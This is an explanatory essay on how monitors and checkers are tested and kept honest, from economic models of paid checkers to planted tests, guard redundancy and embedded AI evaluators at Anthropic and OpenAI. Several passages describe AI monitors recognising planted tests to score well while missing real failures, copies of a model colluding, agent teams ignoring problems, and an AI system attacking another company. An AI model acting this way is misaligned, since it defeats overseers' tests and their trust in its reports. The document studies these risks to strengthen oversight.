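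Let q be the probability that Ann takes money, w Bob's wage, and c what the effort of counting costs him. If Bob counts, he knows what to report and is left with w − c. If he doesn't, the best he can do is guess the likelier answer, which earns him max(q, 1 − q) × w on average. Counting is therefore worthwhile if

w > c / min(q, 1 − q).

If counting costs Bob $5 worth of effort and Ann takes money one night in ten, she has to pay more than $50 a night. If she takes it one night in a hundred, she has to pay more than $500.

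Ann can spend less by paying more for the rarer answer, as in Rahman's worked example. If tests happen one night in ten, she could pay $5.56 for a correct report of a match and $50 for a correct report of a mismatch. Whichever answer Bob guesses, he earns $5 on average. If he counts, he earns $10 on average, but counting takes $5 worth of effort, so he is equally well off. A slightly higher payment makes counting the better choice and brings Ann's cost to a little over $10 a night. But the payment for a mismatch grows as the tests get rarer, and Rahman acknowledges that in practice there may be a limit to what an employer can pay.

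When a real theft causes a mismatch, Bob loses his pay for reporting it, because Ann didn't take the money. But he can't tell who took it when he counts what's left. If Ann takes money on ten nights in a hundred and a waiter steals on one other night, Ann causes ten of the eleven mismatches, so Bob does better to report them all.

Someone also has to make sure that Ann pays what she owes. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed in 1972 that the monitor should be the owner, who keeps whatever is left after paying wages. Rahman objects that the owner has a reason not to confirm that workers earned their pay, because it comes out of money the owner would otherwise keep. In a version with two workers, Rahman arranges the payments so that whatever one person loses, another gains. The owner then spends nothing and has no reason to lie about the tests.

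Bob might also find a shortcut, such as weighing the cash instead of counting it. If the shortcut sometimes produces different reports from counting, Ann can design payments that make it unprofitable. If it produces statistically the same reports as counting, whatever the waiters do, it catches thefts just as well and Ann needn't care. Bob might then find a shortcut to the shortcut, but Rahman proves that, under reasonable assumptions such as a finite number of options, the sequence ends. So Ann doesn't need a second checker to watch Bob, but she must keep her tests secret.

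### When the checker knows the answer

Suppose a waiter finds out which nights Ann takes money and tells Bob. Bob can then send the right report without counting. He saves $5 worth of effort a night and can pay the waiter part of that. The waiter can also steal on any night when Ann takes nothing, because Bob will report a match. Ann's records will show that Bob has never made a mistake.

Rahman calls this lack of protection against collusion a notable weakness. With one worker and one monitor, no payments can stop the monitor from buying the worker's information, but with a second worker, payments can prevent this. Juvenal also expected collusion, writing that the wife would begin her affairs with the guards.

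For AI systems, the reward in training can serve the same purpose as Bob's wage. Developers could plant dangerous commands among the server-repair agent's commands and reward the monitor for sorting them correctly. They shouldn't ask the agent to write the planted commands, because it could word them in a way that the monitor recognizes as a test. If the agent and the monitor are copies of the same model, this might happen without any agreement between them, because both associate the same wording with a test.

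### Planted bombs

Airports use the same idea. Software superimposes a bomb on the X-ray image of an ordinary suitcase, and the screener is supposed to stop the bag. Undercover staff also try to carry weapons through checkpoints. The planted images reveal which screeners have stopped looking, and they make threats appear more often, which helps counter the decline in attention described earlier.

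A planted image tests only the person at the screen, while a smuggled weapon also tests the scanner, the search and the procedures. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover teams in the United States got mock explosives or weapons past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. A checkpoint could score well on planted images and still fail such a test.

A few hundred planted cases are enough for a rough estimate of how often a monitor misses something. If it catches all 300, its developers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of cases like those, since a monitor that missed 1% would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The developers learn little from this about dangers that nobody thought to plant. The planted command that most of Anthropic's testers let through was plainly dangerous, and they might have caught a subtle one even less often.

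A language model may also recognize the cases its developers have planted. Invented file names or a command unrelated to the task could reveal the test. Apollo Research studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is in a test, among the reasons why testing only the finished model is not enough. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that Apollo's joint work with OpenAI showed that this awareness affects how models behave.

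Suppose an AI monitor identifies 80% of planted commands as tests. If it catches 99% of those but only 50% of the commands it classifies as real, it will score about 89% on the test (0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 50%) but catch 50% in service. This score would mislead the developers as much as if the monitor had been given the answers.

A monitor's suspicion that it is being tested does harm only if it can tell tests from real commands. If it treated every dangerous command as a possible test, it would work equally well all the time. Developers can check for this problem by asking another model to separate planted commands from real ones. If that model does better than chance, the monitor might too. Developers can also plant close copies of failures that happened in service and compare the monitor's test score with the share of real failures it caught, though that share is known only as far as people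 later discover the failures by other means.

### More guards, less security

If tests show that a monitor misses too much, adding another may not help. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued against automatically adding guards at nuclear sites. Larger guard forces seemed an obvious improvement after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but Sagan gave three reasons why they could make a site less secure.

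An added safeguard can cause a failure that defeats all the others. In 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Similarly, a new guard may turn out to be a thief who knows the whole security plan. If one guard in 1,000 secretly works for thieves, the chance that a force includes at least one such guard is about 1% for a force of ten and 5% for a force of fifty.

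Guards may also shirk because they expect others to do the work. Suppose one guard working alone notices 90% of intruders. Two guards who were each that alert, and whose lapses were independent, would miss only 1%. If each relaxed enough to notice only 60%, together they would miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4), more than the 10% the single guard missed. Adding the second guard lets more intruders through if both guards' detection rates fall below about 68%.

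Sagan's remaining reason is overconfidence. People who feel well protected take larger risks, so a site with more guards might accept more dangerous material or store it less carefully. Before the Tempe crash, Uber similarly held back the car's automatic braking because an operator was there to take over.

Sagan drew on accidents and organizational research rather than measurements of guard forces, so the argument shows that extra guards can backfire but not how often. A second guard who stays alert and makes different mistakes still helps a great deal. Managers can check whether they have such a guard by testing both guards together, since testing each alone would miss the shirking.

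### Who is responsible in a team of agents

Teams of AI agents can shirk in much the same way, though not from boredom. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., November 2026) investigated why such teams can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and when they found a problem, they more often ignored it or passed it on.

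Developers could name one agent as the safety lead or write down which checks each agent has to make. Either would assign responsibility clearly, whereas under a general invitation to criticize, each agent may leave it to another to object.

Mutual monitoring therefore requires that each monitor can see the others' work, has a definite duty to check it, and has the power to act on what it finds. The monitors also mustn't all fail together. The throttle chip and the engine processor meet these requirements well, because each has a fixed check to perform and can close the throttle alone. Making one of the three copies the safety lead might reduce the diffusion of responsibility, but the copies would still share their blind spots. The lead would also become a single point of failure, so developers would need to test it with planted commands.

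### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies that build AI planners usually build and test the monitors as well, and they profit when the test results allow a release. An outside evaluator can check their work if it has enough access, has no reason to be lenient, and can publish what it finds.

Evaluators used to see mostly finished models. Apollo Research argues that this is too late, because a model can cause harm inside the company developing it before it is released. It also argues that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to alarms. In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Apollo Research says tests of the finished model could not have caught this. In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies.

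Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

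OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, and two organizations that study how AI models behave and work internally, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of the assessors' access, which can include unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on "what each evaluation needs". In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

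| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with selected tests and transcripts |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Non-public information | Confidential information, and statements by staff that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
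| What the evaluator can reveal about these limits | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affected the conclusions, and which statements OpenAI declined to confirm | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

Access to people is one of the main differences. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. An employee who wanted to report a broken monitor might not want to do so with the company involved.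 OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Anthropic's policy on independence is that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its first assessment, although it used Anthropic's models for free. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Transluce also takes no payment, but OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends.

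Goodfire is harder to class as an outside check. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. All the evaluators also depend on the companies for future access, which could make them reluctant to offend them.

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

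*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. Its right to redact them, however, has mattered a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work at the company and about fifteen interviews. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That aim is reasonable, but readers have to trust METR's judgment instead of checking it.

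OpenAI's terms also affect when the public learns of a problem. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. The delay is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit, but less so for evidence that a monitor has been missing failures for months. Transluce can take disputes over redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings, so its members can compare them with the published version and ask why something is missing.

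One of the planned assessments tests monitors directly. METR has already stress-tested monitors with OpenAI, and the two have agreed in outline to do so again. Such a test can combine planted cases with outside accountability, because someone other than the monitor's developers chooses the cases. METR could report that a monitor missed too many of them, but OpenAI's managers, its board or a regulator would have to decide how to respond.
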